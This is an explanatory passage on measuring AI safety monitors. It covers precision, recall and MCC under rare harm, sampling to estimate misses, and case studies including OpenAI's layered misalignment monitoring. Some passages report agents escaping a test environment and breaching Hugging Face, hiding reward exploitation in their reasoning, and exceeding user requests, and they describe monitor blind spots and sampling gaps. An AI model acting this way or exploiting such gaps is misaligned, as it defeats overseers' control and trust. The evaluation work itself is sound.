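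The class sizes are much more useful than MCC for recovering the counts. If a paper states that its test set had 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless transcripts, a recall of 0.80 means 80 true positives and 20 misses. Only a total of 278 flagged transcripts would then give a precision of 0.288, so there were 198 false alarms and 9,702 true negatives. Even if the paper rounds precision to 0.29, the number of false alarms must be between 192 and 200.

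### Checking whether published scores are possible

The same algebra can expose mistakes in published scores. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) gives a method, covering 20 scores, for checking whether any confusion matrix could have produced the scores reported. Given the numbers of positives and negatives, the method tries each possible TP and uses each score, allowing for rounding, to find the values of TN that would fit. If no whole-number values of TP and TN fit all the scores, the scores can't have come from the test as described.

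Kovács and Fazekas (2023) released this method as free software called *mlscorecheck*. In their example, a test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and a paper reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. A monitor with 81 true positives and 850 true negatives would get these scores. An accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, because it would require about 932.1 correct verdicts, and no whole number of correct verdicts gives an accuracy that rounds to 0.8474.

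A failed check proves that there is an error in the scores or in the assumed test set-up. Scores that pass may still be wrong, because wrong scores can happen to be compatible with each other.

The most common wrong assumption is probably about averaging. Researchers often split their data into several parts, called folds, test on each and report the average score, which need not match any single confusion matrix. In a five-fold example from Fazekas and Kovács, the average F1 is 0.744 and the F1 from the pooled counts is 0.743, but the positive likelihood ratio is 8.1 when averaged and 5.9 when pooled. Baygin and colleagues found that the software wrongly flagged fold averages as inconsistent when they set it to treat the data as one pooled test set. The software has a separate test for averages, but it handles only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy. A developer who averages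 F1 over categories of harm without publishing the counts therefore makes the result hard to check.

Impossible scores are not rare in at least one field. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. They used an older tool, DConfusion, to rebuild the confusion matrices behind 2,456 published results, then tested whether each was consistent with the other figures in its paper.

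| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 262 | 10.7% |
| Consistent | 1,479 | 60.2% |
| Could not be checked | 715 | 29.1% |

Shepperd and colleagues found that 15% of the results they could check were inconsistent, and that these came from 16 of the 49 papers. They note that some of the errors may be simple copying mistakes, and that their papers were a convenience sample that may not represent other fields. One paper supplied 751 results, so the percentages could depend heavily on a few papers. Fazekas and Kovács add that DConfusion does not account for averaging and can flag correct results as inconsistent, so the true number of errors may be lower than 262.

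The audit's table gives 715 results that could not be checked for lack of information, but its text gives 823, or about a third. Only 715 fits the total of 2,456.

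## How the scores behave when harmful cases are rare

Many benchmarks for monitors contain as many harmful cases as harmless ones, while real traffic may contain one harmful case in a hundred or a thousand. If a monitor's recall and false positive rate stay the same, an operator can calculate its precision in that traffic. Write π for prevalence and N for the number of transcripts. The monitor flags recall × πN of the harmful transcripts and false positive rate × (1 − π)N of the harmless ones. N cancels, which leaves

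Precision = π × recall/[π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

The table applies the running example's recall of 0.80 and false positive rate of 0.02 to 10,000 transcripts at three prevalences.

| Prevalence | TP | FP | Precision | F1 | MCC | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 0.976 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.472 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.173 | 0.78 |

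When harm is very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and precision is close to prevalence × recall / false positive rate. Each further tenfold fall in prevalence cuts precision about tenfold. F1 falls with it, while MCC falls more slowly, roughly with the square root of prevalence, and informedness doesn't change.

The formula also gives the false positive rate a monitor needs to reach a given precision. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a monitor with a recall of 0.80 needs a false positive rate of about 0.0008 for half of its flags to be correct. The running example's rate is 25 times as high.

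### Is the fall a defect?

The fall in precision reflects a real change in the operator's work. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers open 26 flagged transcripts for each harmful one, which someone who sees only the informedness of 0.78 would not expect. The monitor is also less useful when harmful cases are rare, and a score that stayed constant would hide this. Using the monitor is better than never flagging only if a miss is worse than FP/TP false alarms, and that ratio rises from 0.025 at a prevalence of 50% to about 2.5 at 1% and about 25 at 0.1%.

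The same fall is a nuisance for a researcher comparing monitors across test sets, because one paper could report an F1 of 0.879 and another 0.423 for the same monitor.

The fall in F1 when harmful cases are rare is a defect only when comparing scores across datasets with different proportions of harmful cases. This problem arises mostly in papers that report F1 on a balanced benchmark as if the monitor would score the same in deployment.

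### MCC without its fourth count

Supporters of MCC value it for using all four counts, but the true negatives add little when harm is rare. Dividing the top and bottom of the MCC formula by TN gives

MCC = (TP − FP × FN/TN)/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(1 + FP/TN)(1 + FN/TN)]

If TN grows while the other three counts stay fixed, every fraction with TN underneath goes to zero, and

MCC → TP/√[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)] = √(precision × recall)

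This gives the running example's limit of 0.480, and its actual MCC is 0.472. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the limit is 0.175 and the MCC is 0.173. At the limit, MCC equals the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 is their harmonic mean. Both then ignore the harmless transcripts that the monitor passed, which is the flaw MCC's supporters criticize in F1.

The limit is consistent with the table, where MCC keeps falling. In the derivation, the monitor passes every harmless transcript that the evaluator adds, so precision stays at 0.288. In the table, the monitor flags 2% of the harmless transcripts at every prevalence, so precision falls towards zero, which causes MCC to fall too.

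### The best threshold at one in a million

Prevalence also changes which threshold gives the best score. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, simulated scores for events with a prevalence from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, keeping the distribution of scores within each class the same. In one set of simulations the two classes overlapped moderately (an AUC of about 0.90), and in the other they were almost separate (an AUC above 0.99). The table gives the range of thresholds that maximised each metric. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with informedness, so the two have the same best threshold.

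| Separation | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.552–0.992 | 0.532–0.992 | 0.242–0.599 |
| Strong | 0.426–0.842 | 0.426–0.842 | 0.223–0.776 |

The best thresholds for F1 and MCC rose as events became rarer. The two thresholds covered almost the same range, as we would expect, because both scores average precision and recall. Nikolopoulos found a similar result for a model that predicts loan defaults. As defaults were removed from the test data, reducing their share from 6.64% to 0.1%, the best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.71.

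The spread for balanced accuracy is probably sampling noise. Nikolopoulos shows that its best threshold is the score that both classes are equally likely to produce, which doesn't depend on prevalence. For the moderately separated scores, that threshold is about 0.39. But each simulated dataset had only 100 events, or 20 at the lowest prevalence, so the best threshold in any one dataset could be well away from 0.39.

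Nikolopoulos regards the drift in F1 and MCC as a structural failure, because a monitor with a threshold close to 1 almost never raises an alarm. The cost view suggests otherwise. Suppose an operator counts a miss as 100 false alarms. On the moderately separated scores, the cheapest threshold is 0.39 at a prevalence of 1 in 100 and about 0.85 at 1 in a million. The threshold has to rise because these scores do not adjust to the new prevalence. (With recalibrated scores, the operator would keep one threshold throughout.)

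Nikolopoulos accepts that the threshold rises if the harm from each type of error is fixed, but argues that in many settings a miss becomes proportionally worse as the event becomes rarer. This may be true for a bank regulator, who takes a default in a supposedly safe portfolio as a warning about the whole portfolio. It seems less likely for most safety monitors, because missing a request for help with a weapon does about the same harm whether such requests are common or rare.

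The proposed replacement is recall/(α × false positive rate + 1 − α), where the operator chooses α between 0 and 1. Prevalence does not appear in the formula, so the best threshold hardly changes as harmful cases become rarer. For the moderately separated scores and an α of 0.5, that threshold averages 0.391, which gives a recall of about 0.91 and a false positive rate of about 0.078. At a prevalence of 1 in a million, reviewers would open about 86,000 false alarms for each real event. The threshold is stable because the score does not measure this workload. On the loan data, the new score's best thresholds stayed within a narrower absolute range than those for F1 and MCC, but they varied about as much relative to their average.

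### Precision-recall curves and their area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Many researchers prefer it to the ROC curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued for this choice in a 2015 paper on imbalanced datasets, *The precision-recall plot is more informative than the ROC plot*.

Suppose a second monitor has the running example's recall of 0.80 but a false positive rate of 0.005 instead of 0.02. On a ROC plot the two points are 0.015 apart, which is barely visible. At a prevalence of 1%, the second monitor's precision is 0.618 and the running example's is 0.288. This difference is easy to see on a precision-recall plot, but a reader of the ROC plot would have to calculate it.

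The area under the precision-recall curve is approximately the average of the monitor's precision at each harmful case in its ranking. In the nine-transcript example from the section on ROC curves, the first monitor reaches the four harmful transcripts at precisions of 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, so its area is 0.83. The monitor that ranked a harmless transcript first has an area of 0.68, although both have an AUC of 0.80. If every harmless transcript appeared ten times, both AUCs would still be 0.80, but the areas would be 0.59 and 0.19. A random ranking has an area of about the prevalence, not 0.5, so an area is hard to interpret without the prevalence.

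From results like these, many researchers have concluded that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong. They show that both areas average the false positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the positive cases:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

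Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate/share of cases flagged)

Few cases are flagged at high thresholds, so dividing by the share flagged gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. In the nine-transcript example, the first monitor ranks a harmful transcript (0.6) directly below a harmless one (0.7), and does so again lower down (0.35 and 0.4). Swapping either pair raises AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Swapping the higher pair raises the precision-recall area from 0.83 to 0.89, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any such mistake improves AUC equally, while the precision-recall area improves more when the mistake is at a higher score.

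Which mistakes matter most depends on how people will use the monitor, not just on how rare harmful cases are. If the operator can act on only the most suspicious cases, the top of the ranking matters most and the precision-recall area is a sensible choice. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. If misses are very serious, the operator will set a low threshold, and mistakes further down the ranking will determine how many harmful cases get through. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC here. But AUC gives those mistakes no more weight than any others, so an operator who knows the required recall would do better to compare false positive rates at that recall.

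They also warn that improving the precision-recall area can favor groups with more positives. If positives are rare enough in one group, and the model is well calibrated there, the correction that most improves the area almost certainly lies in the other group. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the area. The 5% group gained more, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. In tests on four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect was clearer where the prevalences differed more. If a developer's customers have different rates of misuse, choosing a monitor by this area could therefore favor one that works poorly for the customers with the least misuse.

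McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the precision-recall area was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The source these papers cited most often says only that the *curve* may be more informative. Distinguishing the curve from the area removes much of the dispute, because Saito and Rehmsmeier's title refers to a plot, which shows many possible thresholds, while McDermott and colleagues' proofs are about an area, which merges those thresholds into one number.

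### What the RARE25 challenge reported

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 11 teams in RARE25, a competition to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that raises the risk of cancer. The hidden test set had 3,232 images with early cancer or precancerous growth and 23,176 without, so about 12% were positive. To imitate routine check-ups, the organisers also drew 1,000 random samples with one positive image for every 100 negative ones. They ranked the teams by precision at 90% recall, and also reported AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve.

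The detector from the winning team, IMSY, had a precision of 0.320 at 90% recall on the full test set, but a median of only 0.035 on the samples with rarer positives. The lower prevalence explains almost all of the drop. A precision of 0.320 on the full set implies a false positive rate of about 0.27, for which the formula gives a precision of 0.033 at one positive per 100 negatives. In routine check-ups, about 28 of every 29 flagged images would be false alarms. The detector's AUC of 0.920 on the full set gives little indication that so many of the flags would be wrong.

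The team with the largest precision-recall area also changed, from IMSY on the full set (0.822) to UT on the samples with rarer positives (median 0.532). IMSY had the highest precision at 90% recall in both. Prevalence alone can't reverse the order of detectors by precision at a fixed recall, because the one with the lower false positive rate has the higher precision at every prevalence. The precision-recall area averages over many levels of recall, and prevalence changes how much a gain at each level adds to the average, so the order can change.

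The ranking can still change by chance. IMSY ranked first on precision at 90% recall in 60% of the samples, and UT ranked first in 30%. Jaspers and colleagues conclude that evaluations for rare conditions should always report precision at the recall doctors require, with a measure of uncertainty.

### Recomputing a balanced benchmark at 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) makes a similar correction for monitors of AI agents. Each monitor reads the opening steps of a plan, all of which look acceptable, and predicts whether the plan will end in an unethical act. The benchmark pairs ethical and unethical plans for the same task, so half of its cases are positive. The paper recalculates precision at a prevalence of 8% and counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the seven monitors in the main comparison met both criteria.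 The table shows five of them, with F1 at 8% prevalence calculated from the miss rate and precision.

| Monitor | F1 on the balanced benchmark | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.139 | 0.349 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.308 | 1.000 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.268 | 0.892 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.318 | 0.445 | 0.54 |
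| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 0.621 | 0.896 | 0.53 |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 on the balanced benchmark but the lowest when only 8% of plans are unethical. It catches more unethical plans than any other model, but it also flags about 14% of the ethical ones, and these false positives lower F1 much more when most plans are ethical. A smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, scored 0.667 in all five of the benchmark's domains, which is the F1 for flagging everything. That is higher than gpt-oss-120B's 0.455 on the balanced benchmark. At 8%, flagging everything would score only 0.15, compared with 0.53 for gpt-oss-120B.

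No monitor passed, but that result depends on the limits the researchers chose. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct would have passed if they had allowed a miss rate of 27% instead of 25%. GPT-5.4 met both limits on academic tasks, and GPT-5-mini met them on academic and legal tasks, although GPT-5-mini had also generated the plans.

The 8% figure is also a rough proxy, based on the share of malicious requests that people send to chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may misbehave at a different rate. If only one plan in 1,000 were unethical, the precision of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct would fall from 0.892 to about 0.09. GPT-5.4 apparently raised no false alarms, so the formula gives it a precision of 1 at any prevalence. But a monitor that raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless cases could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 0.003. If that monitor had GPT-5.4's recall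 and one plan in 1,000 were unethical, its precision could be as low as 0.19.

### When the kind of case changes

These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in the new traffic. That is reasonable if only the proportion of harmful cases changes, but the cases themselves usually change too.

In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5-mini's false positive rate varied widely between domains. Its reported precision and miss rate in each domain imply a false positive rate of 0.005 on academic and cybersecurity tasks, 0.025 on daily life and 0.055 on politics. At the same 8% prevalence, its precision was 0.930 on academic tasks and 0.536 on politics. These rates rest on few errors, since one false alarm in 200 would give 0.005 and eleven would give 0.055. GPT-4o also did worse on politics, with a false positive rate of about 0.065, compared with no false alarms in four other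 domains.

An overall rate can hide this kind of variation. Suppose 200 of the running example's 9,900 harmless transcripts are about chemistry, and the monitor flags 100 of those and 98 of the other 9,700. Its overall false positive rate is still 0.02. If a different service had the same number of transcripts but 2,000 harmless ones about chemistry, the monitor would raise about 1,080 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.288 to 0.069, even with the same prevalence and recall.

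Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers*, with classifiers that block requests and answers about chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations sampled from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and that result matters much more to a chemistry teacher deciding whether to use the system. When setting the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues allowed an increase in false positives of at most 0.5% on conversations with several turns, but a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single questions from the same collection.

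Recall also changes with the kind of case. On academic tasks in *PreAct-Bench*, Gemma3-27B's F1 fell from 0.891 to 0.249 when it could read only the first 40% of the steps before the unethical act. Half of the plans were unethical, so an F1 of 0.249 means it caught at most 28% of the unethical ones. In RARE25, team UT's detector had an average AUC of 0.946 when the team tested it on held-out training images, which came from two hospitals, but 0.771 on a separate development set. Jaspers and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in imaging conditions and hospitals.

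Prevalence and recall can also fall together. Suppose an operator adds a simple filter ahead of the monitor, and the filter removes 70 of the 100 harmful transcripts, all blatant ones that the monitor would have caught. The monitor catches 10 of the remaining 30, so its recall falls to 0.33 and its precision to 0.048. An operator who used the new prevalence of 0.3% but the old recall of 0.80 in the formula would have expected a precision of 0.108.

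## How well the counts are known in a deployed monitor

Evaluators know every label in a test set, but in deployment an operator learns the true labels mainly for the transcripts that the monitor flags, because reviewers read those. If the traffic changes, the operator can therefore measure the new precision within days, but not the new recall, because nobody has read the transcripts that the monitor didn't flag.

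### What the flags alone can show

Suppose reviewers have read all 278 flags in the running example and the operator knows that the monitor read 10,000 transcripts. The table gives the scores if 0, 20 or 200 of the transcripts the monitor passed were harmful.

| Score | 0 misses | 20 misses | 200 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| False positive rate | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
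| Accuracy | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.447 | 0.423 | 0.287 |
| MCC | 0.531 | 0.472 | 0.266 |
| Informedness | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.265 |

The operator can calculate precision and the false discovery rate from the reviewed flags alone. The false positive rate also depends on TN, but when harm is rare almost every pass is harmless, so the operator can treat all the passes as true negatives with little error. Recall, F-beta, the threat score, MCC and informedness depend heavily on the number of misses.

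Comparing two monitors is easier than scoring one. If both run on the same traffic, the total number of harmful transcripts is the same for both, so each extra catch by one monitor is one fewer miss. The running example catches 80 harmful transcripts and the cautious monitor catches 29, so the running example's recall is 2.8 times as high, however many harmful transcripts both missed. It also raises 190 more false alarms for its 51 extra catches, so it is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 3.7 false alarms. An operator can choose between the monitors from reviewed flags alone, but can't tell from those flags whether the better one catches most of the harmful transcripts.

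If reviewers can't read every flag, they should read a random sample. Reading the highest-scoring flags first makes sense for catching harm, but it would usually make precision look too high.

### A measured precision from Snowflake

In October 2026, Snowflake, a data platform company, published figures from a detector that scans AI agent sessions for dangerous activity. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions from the company's internal data.

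| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| Needs more context | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Counting only the confirmed detections gives a precision of 21/610, or 3.4%. If all 28 unresolved sessions were harmful, precision would be 49/610, or 8.0%. Leaving them out gives 21/582, or 3.6%, but this assumes that unresolved sessions are harmful about as often as resolved ones. That is doubtful, because reviewers could not clear the unresolved sessions.

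These are a vendor's own figures, and Snowflake says they do not represent production accuracy. The reviewers saw only sessions that the detector had flagged, applied a conservative standard, and left some cases open. Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake designed the detector to find misuse by people, but the confirmed cases also include agents that went beyond what a user had asked for, so a stricter definition of a positive would lower the precision. Recall cannot be estimated from this review because all 610 sessions had been flagged.

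### Sampling the passes

To estimate recall, an operator has to look for misses among the passes. Reading all of them is seldom practical, so reviewers read a random sample and weight the result back up. If they sample a share s of the passes and find k harmful transcripts, then

Estimated misses = k/s

Estimated recall = TP/(TP + k/s)

With s = 0.05, reviewers would read about 486 of the 9,722 passes, and each harmful transcript they found would represent 20. The sample would contain one of the 20 misses on average, but the chance that it would contain none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

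| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.53–1.00 |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 0.80 | 0.42–0.99 |
| 2 | 19% | 40 | 0.67 | 0.36–0.93 |

The last column gives the range of miss counts reasonably compatible with each result. Finding none, for example, is compatible with up to 71 misses. An operator who reported a recall of 1.00 after 486 clean reviews would be badly overstating the evidence. Reviewers would have to read about 1,350 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 misses.

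Pooling results over time makes the recall estimate more precise. Ten batches like this one would contain 200 misses, and 5% samples would include about ten of them. The estimated recall would typically fall between 0.75 and 0.85. But pooling works only if the traffic and the monitor stay roughly the same. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that changing users and tasks complicate comparisons between models, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

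Operators can also sample more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 500 passes with scores closest to the threshold, and the other five are spread over the remaining 9,222. Reviewers could read 150 of the first group and 336 of the second. Each miss found in the first group would then count as about 3.3 misses, and each one found in the second as about 27. This takes the same 486 reviews but gives an estimate as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,040 would. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring passes. Reviewers can't skip those, because they can't use the monitor's scores to find harmful transcripts that it scored very low.

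### OpenAI's 5% sample

When OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026, it said it could not yet confidently measure false negatives on open-ended traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 29 October, describes a larger system. Activation probes form the first layer. A language model reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent examines what that reviewer flags, and a further automated investigation follows for sensitive work before the system alerts a person.

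According to NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, states that OpenAI does this because it is still testing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

The sample mainly serves to measure how well the probes work. It adds little protection, because a harmful case that the probes miss still has a 95% chance of going unread. In the running example, reviewing 5% of the passes would raise recall from 0.80 to at most 0.81.

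The sample also reveals only the misses of the first layer, the probes. If the reviewer wrongly dismissed a tenth of the 80 harmful transcripts that the probes had flagged, the whole system's recall would fall to 0.72, but a sample of the transcripts the probes passed would not show the drop. NDTV Profit reports that training runs for frontier models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. To estimate the misses in that traffic, the operator would need a sample of the transcripts the reviewer passes.

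Some harmful cases never reach a monitor, so recall measured on monitored traffic leaves them out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active. If a tenth of all harmful transcripts bypassed the running example's monitor, its recall would be 0.80 on monitored traffic but 0.72 on all traffic.

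Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). At that rate, a sample from the running example would contain about 20 of the 10,000 transcripts, with an 82% chance of including none of the 100 harmful ones. Each harmful transcript in the sample would count as 500 in the estimated total. A rate this low is informative only when the traffic is very large or harm is common.

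### What a second model can establish

When a model reviews the sample instead of a person, its verdicts may be wrong. Suppose the reviewing model catches 70% of the harmful transcripts that the first monitor missed and flags 1% of the harmless ones. In the 5% sample, it would flag on average 0.7 harmful transcripts and 4.9 harmless ones. Weighted up, these become 14 real misses and 97 false ones. An operator who accepted every verdict would estimate recall at 80/(80 + 111), or 0.42. If people checked the reviewer's flags and threw out the false ones, the estimate would be 80/(80 + 14), or 0.85. The true recall is 0.80, so the first estimate is far too low and the second somewhat too high.

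People can confirm some of the first monitor's misses by checking what a second model flags, and the weighted number of confirmed misses estimates the minimum total. These checks can't rule out other misses. That requires people to label some of the transcripts that both models passed, because the second model's 70% catch rate is unknown until someone has looked for the cases it missed.

Shared blind spots make this worse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. If an agent omits the evidence, a stronger reviewer reading the same transcript may miss what the first monitor missed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while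 writing reasoning that hides it. So if the reviewer finds less misbehaviour in the sample, the first monitor could have improved, misbehaviour could have become rarer, or agents could have become harder to monitor.

Planted cases avoid the problem of unknown labels, since the tester knows which transcripts are harmful. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. One detection in one attempt is compatible with almost any recall on similar incidents, from about 0.03 to 1. A larger set of planted attacks would narrow this range, but only for the kinds of attack that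 the testers thought to include.

### Intervals for precision and recall

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a share such as precision or recall, the textbook interval is

Share ± 1.96 × √[share × (1 − share)/n]

where n is the denominator, which is the number of flags for precision and the number of harmful cases for recall. The formula breaks down near 0 and 1. If a monitor caught all ten harmful cases in a test, it would give an interval from 1 to 1, as if ten cases had settled the matter.

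The Wilson interval avoids this by including every candidate value for the true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the candidate value. For ten catches out of ten, it runs from 0.72 to 1. If the running example is a fully labelled test set, the Wilson interval is 0.24 to 0.34 for precision (80 of 278) and 0.71 to 0.87 for recall (80 of 100). The 9,900 harmless transcripts don't narrow the interval for recall, because recall is calculated only from the 100 harmful ones.

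Snowflake's 21 confirmed detections in 610 sessions give a precision of 3.4%, with a Wilson interval of 2.3% to 5.2%. The unresolved sessions could raise the precision to 8.0%, which is outside that interval. They matter more here than the sample size, and no formula for sampling error accounts for them.

Evaluators often report recall for each category of harm, and some categories may contain only a few cases. With five harmful cases in a category, a monitor whose true recall is 0.80 will catch all five about a third of the time and three or fewer about a quarter of the time. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that scores from small samples jump between a few possible values and are sometimes undefined. For example, ten cases can produce 286 different confusion matrices, and MCC is undefined for 40 of them. To judge a small group's score,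 the paper compares it with the range of scores that a group of that size would get if the model performed as it does on a larger reference group. The same comparison would show whether chance could explain a monitor's low recall in one category.

### A worked interval for MCC

MCC has no single denominator, so its interval has to combine the uncertainty in all four counts. Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, use a large-sample approximation called the delta method. It multiplies the random variation in each count by how strongly MCC responds to that count. With two classes, this works out as

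Variance of MCC ≈ (1/n) × sum of (cell's share × slope²)

where a cell's slope is the rate at which MCC changes as that cell's share of all cases grows.

| Cell | Share | Slope | Share × slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 0.0080 | 27.22 | 5.93 |
| FN | 0.0020 | −25.06 | 1.26 |
| FP | 0.0198 | −8.85 | 1.55 |
| TN | 0.9702 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to about 8.73. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0296, so the interval is 0.472 ± 0.058, or 0.414 to 0.530. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the 80 true positives and almost none from the 9,702 true negatives.

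Tamura and colleagues also give a version that first applies Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where the distribution of MCC is often lopsided. For the running example, this version gives an interval of 0.412 to 0.528, almost the same as without the transformation. The two versions can differ more in small samples or when MCC is close to 1.

The bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The evaluator draws 10,000 transcripts at random from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, and calculates MCC for that sample. After doing this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the range covering the middle 95% of the MCC values as the interval. If many transcripts come from the same user, the evaluator should instead draw users at random and include all of each user's transcripts. Transcripts from one user tend to resemble each other,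 so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

These intervals all assume that someone has labelled every transcript. If the operator has read the flagged transcripts and found one miss in a 5% sample of those the monitor passed, the total number of misses could be anywhere from 1 to about 109. That uncertainty alone means the MCC could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.53.

### Wrong labels among the passes

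Reviewers' mistakes distort the metrics far more among the transcripts the monitor passes than among those it flags. Suppose reviewers wrongly label one harmless transcript in 500 as harmful. This would change less than half a transcript on average among the 198 false alarms, so precision would hardly move. But it would wrongly turn about 19 of the 9,702 true negatives into misses, and estimated recall would fall from 0.80 to 80/(80 + 20 + 19), or 0.67.

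A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false misses grows in proportion to it. Even if reviewers read all 10,000 transcripts, estimated recall would still be about 0.67. It helps to have a second person check each apparent miss without seeing the first verdict. This takes little work, because a 5% sample would contain only about two apparent misses, one real and one false. Reviewers may also fail to recognise real misses. Those mistakes are harder to find but usually do less harm. If reviewers overlooked a tenth of the real misses, estimated recall would rise only from 0.80 to 0.82.

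*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) shows how much can depend on a few labels. The study examined 481 public files of plain-language instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A keyword search extracted 4,661 lines or sentences, and a language model judged whether each one was a security rule and whether Claude Code had a built-in control that could enforce it. Two security practitioners then labelled 60 items from each of three groups.

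| Classifier's verdict | Items in group | Items labelled | Weight per labelled item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a security rule | 3,791 | 60 | 63.18 |
| Security rule, no matching control | 726 | 60 | 12.10 |
| Security rule, matching control | 144 | 60 | 2.40 |

The weight is the number of items in the group divided by the number labelled. With these weights, the classifier's precision at recognising security rules was 0.894 (95% interval 0.816 to 0.958) and its recall was 0.672 (0.523 to 0.867). Yan calculated the intervals by resampling whole repositories. Without the weights, recall in the labelled sample would be well over 0.9, because the sample heavily underrepresents the group where the misses are.

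The recall estimate rests on only six missed rules, a count worked out from the two scores. Multiplying it by 63.18 gives 379 estimated misses, against about 778 estimated catches. If three of the six labels were wrong, recall would be 0.80 instead of 0.67. That many errors is conceivable, since the two practitioners disagreed on 10% of the 180 items before settling their differences, mostly because one of them counted more items as security rules.

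For the judgment about matching controls, Yan reports a precision of 0.350 and a recall of 1.000, with no interval for the recall. Yan couldn't have obtained a useful one by bootstrapping, because resampling data that contain no misses never produces a miss. But finding no misses among 60 items is compatible with about 35 misses in the group of 726. With roughly 50 correct matches among the 144, recall would then be near 0.6, even before allowing for misses in the largest group.

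The classifier was also never given the rules that the keyword search missed. One practitioner read 50 files in full, and the search had found 63 of the 95 security rules in them, or 66%. If the classifier recognised about two-thirds of those 63, as it did in the main sample, the search and the classifier together would find only about 45% of the security rules in the files.
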